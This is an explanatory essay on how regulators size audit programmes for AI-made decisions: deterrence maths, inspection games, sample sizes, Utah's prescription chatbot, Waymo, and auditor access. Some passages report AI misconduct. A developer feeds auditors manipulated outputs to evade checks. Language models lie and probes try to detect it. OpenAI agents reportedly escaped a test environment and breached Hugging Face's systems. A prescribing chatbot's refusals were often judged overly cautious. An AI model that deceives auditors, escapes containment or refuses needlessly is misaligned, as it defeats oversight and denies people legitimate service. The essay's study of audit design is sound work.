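# How much monitoring capacity regulators need when they delegate decisions to automated systems

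## Finding the audit rate that makes compliance pay

Regulators increasingly let firms and public bodies use AI systems to make decisions such as granting credit, renewing prescriptions or driving cars, and then check only some of those decisions. A regulator's monitoring capacity is the staff time, expertise, legal access, data and computing it can spend on this checking in a given period. How much it needs depends first on how many audits it takes to keep firms within the rules.

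A deployer, meaning a firm or public body that uses an AI system to make decisions, has a reason to break the rules whenever compliance costs money. A lender may leave a forbidden variable in its credit model because it improves default predictions, or skip the human review that the law requires before a refusal. How often a regulator has to audit deployers depends on what they gain from a violation and what they lose if an auditor finds it. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) began the economic treatment of this question by assuming that a person offends if the expected utility of the offence exceeds that of using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. This account is open to dispute for burglars but fits companies better, because they employ people to calculate costs and returns.

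Call the gain from a year's violation G and the fine F. The audit rate a is the share of deployers that the regulator audits in a year, and the detection probability d is the chance that an audit of a deployer that is breaking the rules finds the violation. The regulator then catches a violating deployer with probability a × d. A deployer in that position hands back the gain and pays the fine, so it ends the year at −F; otherwise it keeps G. Its expected profit from the violation is

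(1 − a × d) × G − a × d × F.

Compliance earns zero on the same scale. The deployer therefore complies if the expression is zero or less, which rearranges to

a × d × (F + G) ≥ G, or a ≥ G / (d × (F + G)).

The lowest audit rate that satisfies this condition is the deterrence threshold.

A hypothetical regulator oversees 50 lenders. A violation earns each lender €2 million a year, the fine is €10 million, and an audit detects an existing violation with probability d = 0.6. The threshold audit rate is 2 / (0.6 × 12) = 0.278, or 13.9 audits a year across the 50 lenders, so the regulator needs 14. If d falls to 0.3, the threshold doubles to 0.556 and the regulator needs 28. The value of d depends largely on how many decisions auditors sample and what access they have to the system.

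The formula assumes that the regulator can recover the gain as well as impose the fine. Many models of enforcement assume that it cannot. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) bases its experiments on a model in which a caught offender pays the penalty but keeps the proceeds. The threshold then becomes G / (d × F), which in the invented case is 0.333, or 17 audits a year, three more than the regulator would need if it had the legal power to recover the gain.

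G is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it is easy to overstate. It should include only the profit beyond the best lawful alternative, minus the cost of carrying out the violation. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example involving loan applicants. Approval is worth 1 to an applicant, who can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset statement at a cost of 0.2. An applicant caught faking loses the approval and pays a further penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. Faking saves 0.4 compared with earning the credential, so a 20% chance of detection is enough to cancel the advantage. The applicant would fake the statement if the chance of detection were 5%, but would earn the credential if it were 40%.

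### When the fine has a ceiling

The condition depends only on the product of detection and penalty, so a regulator could in principle raise fines and do fewer audits. With a fine of €100 million, the hypothetical regulator would need two audits a year. Becker argued that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society minimises its losses by pushing the probability of conviction close to zero and raising the punishment correspondingly, because catching people uses up resources while a fine only transfers money. He also gave reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict, and offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. The American felony data he cited generally showed this stronger response to probability.

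For companies, the more important obstacle is that statutes cap fines and limited liability caps what a firm can pay. Suppose the law allows the invented regulator to fine a lender no more than €1 million. The threshold audit rate becomes 2 / (0.6 × 3) = 1.11, and because a rate cannot exceed 1, no amount of auditing deters violations. If the regulator audits all 50 lenders, a violator keeps €2 million with probability 0.4 and loses €1 million with probability 0.6, for an expected profit of €200,000. A second audit in the same year would help only if it could find what the first had missed, which amounts to raising d. For full auditing to deter violations, the fine must reach G × (1 − d) / d, which is €1.33 million here and would be €4.67 million if d were 0.3. A regulator whose maximum fine is lower than this should ask the legislature for a higher one, or for the power to suspend a system,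 before it asks for more auditors.

*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) finds a similar ceiling in a richer model, where a regulator and a firm interact over an indefinite period and the firm can always escape further penalties by closing down. If the worst sanction the firm can suffer is below a bound that depends on its cost of effort, the firm makes no effort even when the regulator can observe its compliance at every moment.

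The threshold also depends on whether the law sets the fine as a multiple of the gain or as a flat sum. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two real examples. China's export control authority charges between five and ten times the illicit turnover, while Virginia makes a toll evader pay the unpaid toll plus a fee of up to $100. A multiple of the gain keeps the threshold the same for small and large violations. A flat sum works well against small violations but fails against large ones. With a fixed fine of €10 million and d at 0.6, the invented regulator cannot deter a lender that stands to gain more than €15 million, however often it audits.

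Lenders differ in what they gain from violations and what they fear losing, so a single audit rate deters some of them and not others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best uniform rate generally deters only a certain fraction of the population, so some violations can remain even when the regulator has chosen its rate well. They also find that, once the harm of accusing innocent parties is counted, welfare peaks at the rate that just deters and falls beyond it. An enforcer that does not bear this harm prefers heavy penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts it prefers lighter penalties and more detection. This is a second argument against the two-audit solution with its €100 million fine, since a wrongly accused lender would face the same ruinous sum.

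### If the regulator can change its mind

The threshold of 0.278 depends on the regulator announcing the rate and sticking to it. If the announcement works, all 50 lenders comply, and the regulator pays for 14 audits a year that find nothing. A regulator free to revise its plan would then cut the audits, the lenders would notice, and violations would return. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Many of the early problems came from arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys them. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) uses the framework to describe police and criminals.

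Write K for the cost of an audit and R for what finding a violation is worth to the regulator. The payoffs, with the deployer's first and the regulator's second, are these:

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer violates | G − d × (F + G), d × R − K | G, 0 |
| Deployer complies | 0, −K | 0, 0 |

Suppose that an audit of a violator is worth its cost (d × R > K) and that a deployer certain of an audit would comply. No combination of fixed choices is then stable. If deployers violate, the regulator wants to audit, which makes them want to comply. Once they comply, the regulator wants to stop auditing, and they violate again. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. Deployers are indifferent when a = G / (d × (F + G)), the same threshold as before. The regulator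 is indifferent when the share of violators, v, satisfies v × d × R = K, so v = K / (d × R).

The fine appears in the first expression but not the second. If an audit in the invented case costs 6% of what a discovery is worth, then v = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.1, so five of the 50 lenders break the rules while the regulator carries out 14 audits. Doubling the fine to €20 million lowers the number of audits to eight but leaves the number of violators at five, which illustrates Tsebelis's paradox that higher penalties reduce inspection and not violations. Violations fall when auditing becomes more attractive to the regulator, for example through cheaper audits or a higher d. If d drops to 0.3, the equilibrium has 28 audits and ten violating lenders.

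The same arithmetic appears in AI training. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model that solves programming tasks and a second model that audits its answers as players in such a game, where stiffer penalties for the solver weaken the auditor's incentive to check. Continually adjusting both rewards as the models learn cut the solver's hallucinations by up to 52% on programming benchmarks.

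How seriously a regulator should take the paradox depends on the payoffs and on how people arrive at the equilibrium. *Does Punishment Matter?* (Pradiptyo, 2007) revised the payoffs using empirical studies of criminal justice and found that severity may affect offending after all. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) replaced calculating players with finite populations of citizens and inspectors who copy whoever is doing better. Chance then eventually eliminates one strategy or the other. High penalties make crime more likely to die out, as do penalties barely above the gain from crime, while crime is most likely to take over at penalties in between. When inspectors are very rare, however, the penalty has no effect, and crime takes over if it starts below the level at which inspection breaks even. The extreme outcomes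 deserve little weight because the model lets nobody reintroduce a strategy once it has died out, whereas lenders have lawyers who could suggest it again. The warning about very small inspectorates is more interesting, though it also assumes that people only imitate each other.

### What people do in the laboratory

In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) designed an experiment to test the prediction. In the follow-up with Junker, 196 participants at the University of Leipzig played 30 rounds. Half could steal from one another, and the other half were inspectors, who could each spend 5 points to check on one person. A thief gained 5 points from each theft and the victim lost 10. An inspector who discovered a theft received 10 points. Thieves who were caught lost 6 points in one condition and 25 in the other, and the order of the conditions varied across sessions.

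In equilibrium, the inspection rate would have been 83% under the mild punishment and 20% under the harsh one, with theft at 50% under both. Inspection did fall when punishment rose, but by much less than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people are not the perfect strategists the theory assumes. Inspectors under harsh punishment kept inspecting more often than was in their own interest, and thieves responded by stealing less. A public agency may not show the same inertia, because it has to justify inspections that find nothing to a finance ministry every year, a pressure laboratory participants don't face.

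Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, separated what enforcers do from what offenders believe. Their 675 participants formed groups of three. One member could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. If detected, that member lost the points and paid a sanction of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. Another member bought a detection probability between 0.25 and 0.85, which the potential taker could not see. At the lowest sanction, deterring a purely selfish, risk-neutral taker requires a detection probability of 1,500 / 1,600 = 0.94, which is above the 0.85 maximum. At the highest sanction, 0.44 is enough.

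When someone had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers bought more detection at higher sanctions, the reverse of what the mixed equilibrium implies. Potential takers did not anticipate this. They estimated nearly the same detection probability at every sanction level, even though they earned money for guessing correctly. The game lasted a single round, so nobody could learn from experience, and a supervised lender would usually know more about its regulator than these participants knew about each other. Still, the result matters for regulators because the a in the deterrence condition is the audit rate that deployers believe they face. A regulator that raises its fines and says nothing about its audits may not change that belief.

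### Publishing the rate and hiding the draw

Committing to an inspection schedule changes the inspection game more than any fine does. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, considers an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a randomised schedule, the schedule is the same as it would be without commitment, but the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. For the invented regulator, five lenders violate the rules without commitment and none do with it, although the number of audits is 14 in both cases. The difference comes entirely from the lenders' confidence that the audits will happen even if everyone complies.

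It is hard for a regulator to convince firms that it will inspect as promised. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) gives some reasons. A court can hardly verify that a regulator has broken a promise to inspect at random, and political pressure can push a regulator away from plans that made sense when it announced them. Reputation helps, mainly where the regulator deals with many firms or with the same firms repeatedly.

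Randomness is worth this trouble because predictable audits deter less. If the invented regulator publishes in January the names of the 14 lenders it will audit, those 14 comply and the other 36 know they won't be audited that year. If it publishes only the number and draws the names by lot, all 50 face the threshold rate. Predictable dates also weaken audits, because a deployer who knows when the auditors will come can often restore an approved model or adjust a cut-off score the week before, which pushes d towards zero for violations of that kind.

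A regulator that draws lenders' names by lot should return each name to the pool after an audit. If each lender can be audited only once a year, one audited in February is safe for the rest of the year. Returning names wastes some draws on repeats, but not many. With replacement, 16 draws give a year-long violation at least the one-in-six chance of discovery that the condition requires, provided that a repeat audit is a fresh chance to find it. Von Stengel's proviso about remaining inspections suggests that it would also be a mistake to use up the year's audits by autumn.

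Wagner and Knoepfle, however, make a serious argument for predictable inspections. They open with Boeing's 737 MAX. To save money, the US aviation regulator had increasingly let manufacturers certify their own aircraft, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work. Two crashes then killed 346 people. Wagner and Knoepfle model how a regulator that cannot commit to future inspections might keep inspecting. If inspections follow a known calendar, the firm can see when the regulator skips one, which destroys the regulator's credibility and with it the firm's effort. If inspections are random, the firm cannot tell whether the regulator drew no inspection or has stopped inspecting. Without commitment, therefore, a periodic schedule combined with lower fines for firms that report their own lapses does at least as well as any random schedule. With commitment, random inspections achieve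 the same compliance at lower cost.

Ahmadzadeh reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Random inspection helps only a regulator that can commit to both its inspections and the standards it will set afterwards. A regulator that can commit only to standards can still force itself to inspect. It announces that if a firm's report calls for an inspection and none follows, the firm will face a standard so strict that it would leave the market. The regulator would then lose everything it hoped to gain from that firm by skipping the inspection.

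Whether a regulator needs random audits depends mainly on how quickly a deployer can undo a violation. In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, compliance is a lasting condition. A firm that neglects it may fall out of compliance at some random moment and cannot simply restore it on the eve of an inspection. That seems right for an aircraft design, and perhaps for a lender that never built a working complaints department, but wrong for a software setting. If a deployer can reverse a violation overnight, the regulator needs random audits, and because it cannot commit to them, it needs a substitute for commitment. Wagner and Knoepfle mention two that are already in use. One body can plan the inspections while another carries them out, or the regulator can sample at random and keep inspection records that anyone can check. A regulator of lenders could make its random draw in front of witnesses and publish,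 at the end of the year, which lenders it audited, so that lenders could check that there were 14.

### Short budgets and the lessons of past audits

Many regulators cannot afford the threshold rate, and deterrence does not shrink in proportion to the shortfall. If the invented regulator has money for ten audits and spreads them over all 50 lenders, the audit rate is 0.2 and a violation still earns each lender an expected €560,000, so in the model nobody complies. If it instead announces that it will draw the ten from a named group of 35, the rate within the group is 0.286, and those 35 comply while the other 15 do not. This policy is hard to defend in public, but it is better than ten audits that deter no one. A regulator would presumably include the lenders whose violations do the most harm in the group.

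Das, Yu and Zhang treat the problem more generally. In their model, people make claims to an agency, as applicants for US disability and old-age support do when they declare assets below $2,000, and the agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each kind of claim. If several equilibria are possible, the agency assumes that claimants will reach the one that is worst for it. The solution sets the probabilities so that false claims of different sizes become about equally unattractive, which means more audits where the gain is large relative to the penalty. Applied to the invented lenders, who face a fixed fine of €10 million, this gives an audit rate of 0.152 for a violation worth €1 million, 0.278 for one worth €2 million and 0.476 for one worth €4 million. The agency may also do best to tolerate the smallest false claims.

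Das and colleagues find that an exactly optimal audit plan need not exist, because agents at the threshold are indifferent and may choose to cheat. The agency therefore has to go slightly above the threshold, as the invented regulator does by rounding 13.9 audits up to 14. Waiting to see the year's claims before fixing the audit rates brings no advantage under the paper's assumptions, one of which is that no single agent can shift the overall pattern of claims. That assumption is shaky with 50 lenders, a few of them large. The paper also finds that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the agency. This contradicts Tsebelis on its face, but the results differ because Das and colleagues assume commitment and Tsebelis does not.

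Data from past audits should make future ones more productive. When New York City's inspectors of illegally divided housing began using data to pick their targets, the share of cases with conditions bad enough for an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, cite this success and then show how little a high hit rate may mean for deterrence. In their model, the environment switches between a risky state, in which opportunities for violation arise, and a safe one, and the regulator learns about the state only by monitoring. The paper compares a regulator that ignores the data, one that uses them to monitor wherever the current risk justifies the current cost, and one that also counts the value of what it will learn.

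In the long run, the second regulator does no better than the first. It stops monitoring as soon as conditions look safe and then cannot detect a change. Where deployers respond strategically, its violation rate is at least as high as that of the first regulator, which ignores the data, and its savings on monitoring exactly offset the extra harm. The third regulator never stops monitoring entirely while the information is useful. Because it has its own reason to monitor, deployers expect more monitoring and violate less, so its interest in information partly substitutes for a commitment to monitor. Higher fines also reduce violations under the third regulator, whereas under the first two they reduce only monitoring, as in the inspection game.

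For the invented regulator, this suggests keeping some of the 14 audits for lenders whose record looks clean, even though those audits will lower its hit rate. Complaints and whistleblowers ease the problem because they provide information about places nobody is auditing, and Che and colleagues find that with such a channel even the short-sighted use of data can be worthwhile. The advantage disappears if deployers can see the same detection record as the regulator and work out when its suspicion is low. A regulator therefore has good reason to publish its overall audit rate and keep its risk scores secret. It is less clear how well it can keep them secret in a market of 50 firms. In the model, the population is very large, and each agent so rarely gets the chance to offend that it ignores the future. A lender, by contrast, deals with its regulator year after year, remembers each audit and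 what it found, and may redesign a violation after being caught once.

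## Working out how many decisions to sample and what access to require

The invented regulator's 14 audits a year are enough only if d is 0.6, and d depends mostly on how many decisions the auditors read. Suppose that a lender's violation affects a share r of its decisions and that auditors draw n files at random. A reviewer who reads an affected file recognises the fault with probability s, the reviewer's sensitivity. Each file then exposes the violation with probability r × s, and all n files fail to expose it with probability (1 − r × s)^n. The detection probability is therefore

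d = 1 − (1 − r × s)^n.

If one of the 50 lenders skips a legally required human check in 1% of its decisions, and reviewers notice the omission in 80% of the affected files (s = 0.8), sampling 115 of the lender's files gives d = 0.6. Raising d to 0.95 takes 373 files. The table shows the number of files needed at other violation rates, with s still at 0.8.

| Share of decisions affected | Files for d = 0.3 | Files for d = 0.6 | Files for d = 0.95 |
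|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 11 | 36 |
| 1% | 45 | 115 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 446 | 1,145 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 4,459 | 11,454 | 37,446 |

When r × s is small, the sample needed for d = 0.95 is close to 3 / (r × s), so detecting a violation that is ten times rarer requires reviewing about ten times as many files.

Within a single audit, each further file adds less than the one before. The regulator can deter the 1% violation by reading 1,260 files a year in 28 audits of 45 files (d = 0.3), or 1,610 in 14 audits of 115 files (d = 0.6). With nine audits (d = 0.95), it has to read 3,357. Many shallow audits therefore require less reading than a few deep ones, but opening each audit also has a cost, so the best mix depends on how that cost compares with the cost per file.

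A lender might try to avoid being caught by breaking the rule less often. Suppose it skips the check in only 0.1% of decisions and gains €200,000 instead of €2 million. With 115 files, d drops to 0.088, but the flat €10 million fine is now 50 times the gain. The threshold audit rate is therefore 0.223, and the 14 audits still deter the lender. If the law instead set the fine at five times the gain, the threshold for the small violation would be 1.9, which no regulator can reach. A fine proportional to the gain deters small and large violations equally only if auditors are equally likely to find both.

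The formula does not include the number of decisions the system makes. With the same fault rate, a random draw from a million files contains about the same share of faulty ones as a random draw from a thousand. Reaching d = 0.6 takes 110 files for a lender that decides 1,000 applications a year and 115 for one that decides a million. The smaller lender needs slightly fewer because 110 files are a noticeable part of 1,000, so each sound file the auditors set aside slightly raises the share of faulty files among the rest. The draw has to be random and cover the whole period, because even reading every file from one day in June would not reveal a data feed failure that lasted one week in March.

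Auditors who know where faults are concentrated can find them with fewer files than a purely random sample would need. If 1% of all decisions are faulty, and half of those faults fall in a tenth of the decisions, such as those close to the cut-off score, the fault rate in that tenth is 5%. Checking 23 files from that group would then find as many faults, on average, as checking 115 drawn at random from all decisions. Some of the sample should still come from elsewhere, because a lender may learn which files auditors tend to check.

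Regulators seldom know their reviewers' sensitivity, s, though it affects the required sample size as much as the violation rate does. Halving s doubles the sample needed. A regulator can measure s by adding files with known faults to the reviewers' pile and counting how many they catch. If the file lacks the information that would reveal a fault, s is zero for that fault, and a larger sample does not help.

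### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, a chatbot built by the company Doctronic has interviewed patients in Utah who want to renew a prescription for one of about 190 common drugs. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. The contract, which the state posted as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires a licensed physician to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

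Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) gave a different number, repeating a Politico report that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so that would mean more than 2,000 reviews. The contract supports the smaller figure, and the health law professor Michelle Mello reads it the same way in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* (2026), from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. However, the contract counts patients rather than prescriptions, and one patient may renew several drugs. The phase also doesn't end automatically at 250 patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, makes consistent safety a condition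 for moving to the next phase. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

If 250 reviews find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. This is the r that solves (1 − r)^250 = 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance of finding no errors in 250 reviews would be less than 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean reviews gives nearly the same answer. If reviews detect only 80% of errors (s = 0.8 instead of 1), the bound rises to 1.5%. In a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 mistakes a year.

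Another 1,000 reviews with no serious errors would lower the bound to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare's account of phase two differs from the contract and says the company checks 10% of cases. Under that plan, the bound after the same 1,250 patients would be about 0.9%. To rule out a rate of serious errors above one in 10,000 renewals, physicians would have to review about 30,000 renewals without finding one.

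These bounds are averages over all the drugs patients requested. If ten of the 250 patients took anticoagulants, ten reviews without an error would still leave an upper bound of 26% on the error rate for those drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a physician at about day 90. A minimum number of reviews for each risky group of drugs would suit them better than a single total, so the version that Politico reported would have been the stronger design.

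The actual reviews left some renewals in doubt. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. If these figures came from 250 recommended renewals, about eight would remain in doubt, and the upper bound on the share in doubt would be nearly 6% at 95% confidence. Those eight may not all be errors, since a physician who asks for more information hasn't necessarily found a mistake.

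Physicians also judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew overly cautious. At that rate, a sample of 11 refusals would have a 95% chance of including at least one overly cautious refusal. Sampling approvals and refusals separately makes sense because their errors differ in frequency and harm.

Sample-size calculations assume a clear definition of error, which is hard to settle. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging about the system but less so about the reviews, because when two physicians disagree about whether a file contains a fault, one of them must be wrong. Utah handles this by rating each disagreement by medical risk. In the early reports, none was rated above "minor-to-moderate", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence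 Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the pilot's public page. A regulator that fixes such a scale before the reviews begin can set a separate sample size for each level of harm.

The physicians also judged the renewals on the information that the AI had gathered. The system checks prescriptions against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that this record does not reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. If a patient has developed kidney disease and doesn't mention it, neither the AI nor the reviewer will detect it. For such errors s is close to zero, so 250 clean reviews provide almost no evidence about how common they are. The state has reduced the risk by excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It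 could also obtain full health records, with consent, for a few dozen randomly chosen patients from those reviewed and count what the first review missed. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a newer Utah pilot, August AI, which also checks refills against Surescripts. August AI probably misses the same errors.

The 5–10% monthly sample planned for phase three fits the formula poorly. At 100 renewals a month, even a 10% sample has only an 8% chance of revealing a 1% error rate when s is 0.8. At 10,000 a month, a 5% sample has a 98% chance but requires 500 reviews. A fixed number of files per month would give the same protection at either volume. Utah has nevertheless kept the percentage approach for a newer pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In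 One State* (2026) reports that physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% a month. A hundred reviews that find no errors are still consistent with an error rate of 3%, which is easier to accept when the likely harm is minor, such as dry skin.

### Driverless miles

Road deaths are so rare that the same calculation requires a very large sample. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, applied to miles instead of files, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing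 a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety.

Commercial service has since supplied far more miles than test fleets could. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so RAND requires only 161 million miles to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. Waymo's record is long enough for that, though the analysis is the company's own. The record is still too short for deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, and cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers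 would have a 5% chance of causing none.

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The ban is compatible with the crash record, because construction closures make up a tiny share of all miles and an analysis of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closure without hitting anybody. A few cases were enough to show that the cars could fail to respect a closure, but it would take a large sample of closures to show that such failures are rare. Regulators who want that assurance have to count the dangerous situations separately, as with anticoagulants in Utah, and require the deployer to log each one whether or not anything went wrong.

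### Which questions need more than outputs

Every sample so far requires the auditor to draw from a complete list of decisions. Auditors can answer some questions with only the system's outputs, such as a lender's approvals and refusals. For others, they need logs of how each decision was made, the data the system learned from, or its internals, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output.

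| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Do approval rates differ between groups? | Outputs and group membership for a few thousand decisions | A laptop |
| Did a person check each refusal? | Complete logs with times and names | A laptop |
| Does a forbidden variable change decisions? | Permission to submit test applications, preferably with raw scores returned | A laptop |
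| Where does an unlawful pattern come from? | Training data and records of its preparation | A laptop, or a server if auditors retrain the model |
| Do auditors get the same answers as customers? | Logs of real decisions, or scores and hidden layers | A laptop for a small credit model |
| Does a chatbot lie to customers? | Transcripts and preferably one hidden layer | A server that can run the chatbot's model |

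An auditor needs many decisions to detect differences between groups, but has to read few of them because a computer does the counting. If about half of applicants are approved, the auditor needs roughly 1,600 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of five percentage points between their approval rates. It may be harder to find out which group each applicant belongs to, since lenders don't always record it.

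Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how far these three resources can replace one another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Plotting the combinations that gave equally good audits shows the rate at which an auditor can trade one resource for another, such as access for data. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions in 1,650 small classifiers. With moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap is a property of the outputs. The classifiers had just five inputs and learned from synthetic data, so a real credit model could need more queries than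 the experiment's maximum of 100.

More access also reduces the number of tests needed to detect the use of a forbidden variable. An auditor can submit each test application twice, changing only that variable. If the variable changes 1% of decisions and the auditor sees only approvals and refusals, the auditor needs 299 pairs for a 95% chance of catching a difference. If the lender also returns the raw score, one pair is usually enough, because the score changes even when the decision doesn't.

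Both tests fail if the lender answers auditors from a cleaned-up system. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues had a developer respond to some queries with the model's output for a different, carefully chosen input. They measured how often a probe ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes given only the final prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing they had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. With all three, probes reached only about 0.69, so even full access would not make a regulator certain.

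Auditors can also use logs to catch this trick, although the experiment did not include them. An auditor can resubmit past applications from the lender's records and compare the answers with the decisions customers received. This works only if the logs are complete and the lender has kept the version of the model that made those decisions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires technical documentation and archived logs, but that developers often regard documentation as optional and time-consuming. Utah's contract requires Doctronic to log every decision point and to send the state excerpts from a random sample each month. It would be safer for the state to draw the sample itself. Because the contract also requires Doctronic to identify AI renewals to pharmacists, the state could compare the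 number in the log with the number pharmacies received.

Access to internals helps more with language models, but less dependably. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to recognise lies by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on the same scale. With the hidden layer nearest the output, they scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Deeper layers added almost nothing. But the models had lied because they were told to. On kinds of lie missing from the probes' training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and for one kind it was close to chance. More training data tended to make this slightly worse. A regulator with hidden-layer access to a bank's chatbot would therefore still need examples of the lies it was worried about, such as false reasons for refusing a loan.

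Training data rarely help to establish that a violation happened, because outputs and logs do that more directly. The regulator needs training data when it has to decide what the lender must fix. If the lender refuses one group much more often than others, the cause may be skewed records of past loans or a seemingly neutral variable, such as a postcode, that stands in for a forbidden one. The auditor may then need to remove the variable, retrain the model and see whether the gap in refusal rates closes.

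Most of these audits need little computing power. The largest probes that Goyal and colleagues used had 200,000 parameters, which an ordinary laptop can train. Extracting hidden layers from a language model takes more computing power because somebody has to run the model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it needs a server with specialised chips, though processing 3,000 short transcripts should take less than a day. Regulators are likely to meet a legal obstacle before a computing one. A lender that rents its chatbot from a provider, meaning the company that builds or sells the system, has no internals to hand over, and a regulator with powers only over lenders cannot demand them from the provider.

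Access is hard to negotiate after something has gone wrong. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, while OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A regulator that wants to replay decisions or inspect hidden layers should write those rights into the licence before the deployer's system makes its first decision.

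## Turning the audit plan into staff and money

The invented regulator's 14 audits of 115 files come to 1,610 files a year. At half a day per file, reviewing them takes 805 person-days. For each audit, however few files they read, the auditors also have to settle the scope, obtain and check the lender's data, interview staff, write up the findings and deal with the lender's reply. If this work takes 60 person-days per audit, the 14 audits need another 840. The total is 1,645 person-days a year, or about 8.2 full-time staff with 200 audit days each.

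Only the 200-day assumption has an official counterpart. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the German government's bill to implement the EU AI Act, budgets 768,000 minutes a year for eight posts at one agency, or 200 eight-hour days per post. The half day per file assumes that a reviewer can check the log against a fixed rule, because a vaguer standard would take longer to apply.

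Each plan in the table just deters the lender that skips the required human check in 1% of its decisions.

| Audits a year | Files per audit | Detection probability | Person-days | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 45 | 0.30 | 2,310 | 11.6 |
| 14 | 115 | 0.60 | 1,645 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 148 | 0.70 | 1,608 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 373 | 0.95 | 2,219 | 11.1 |

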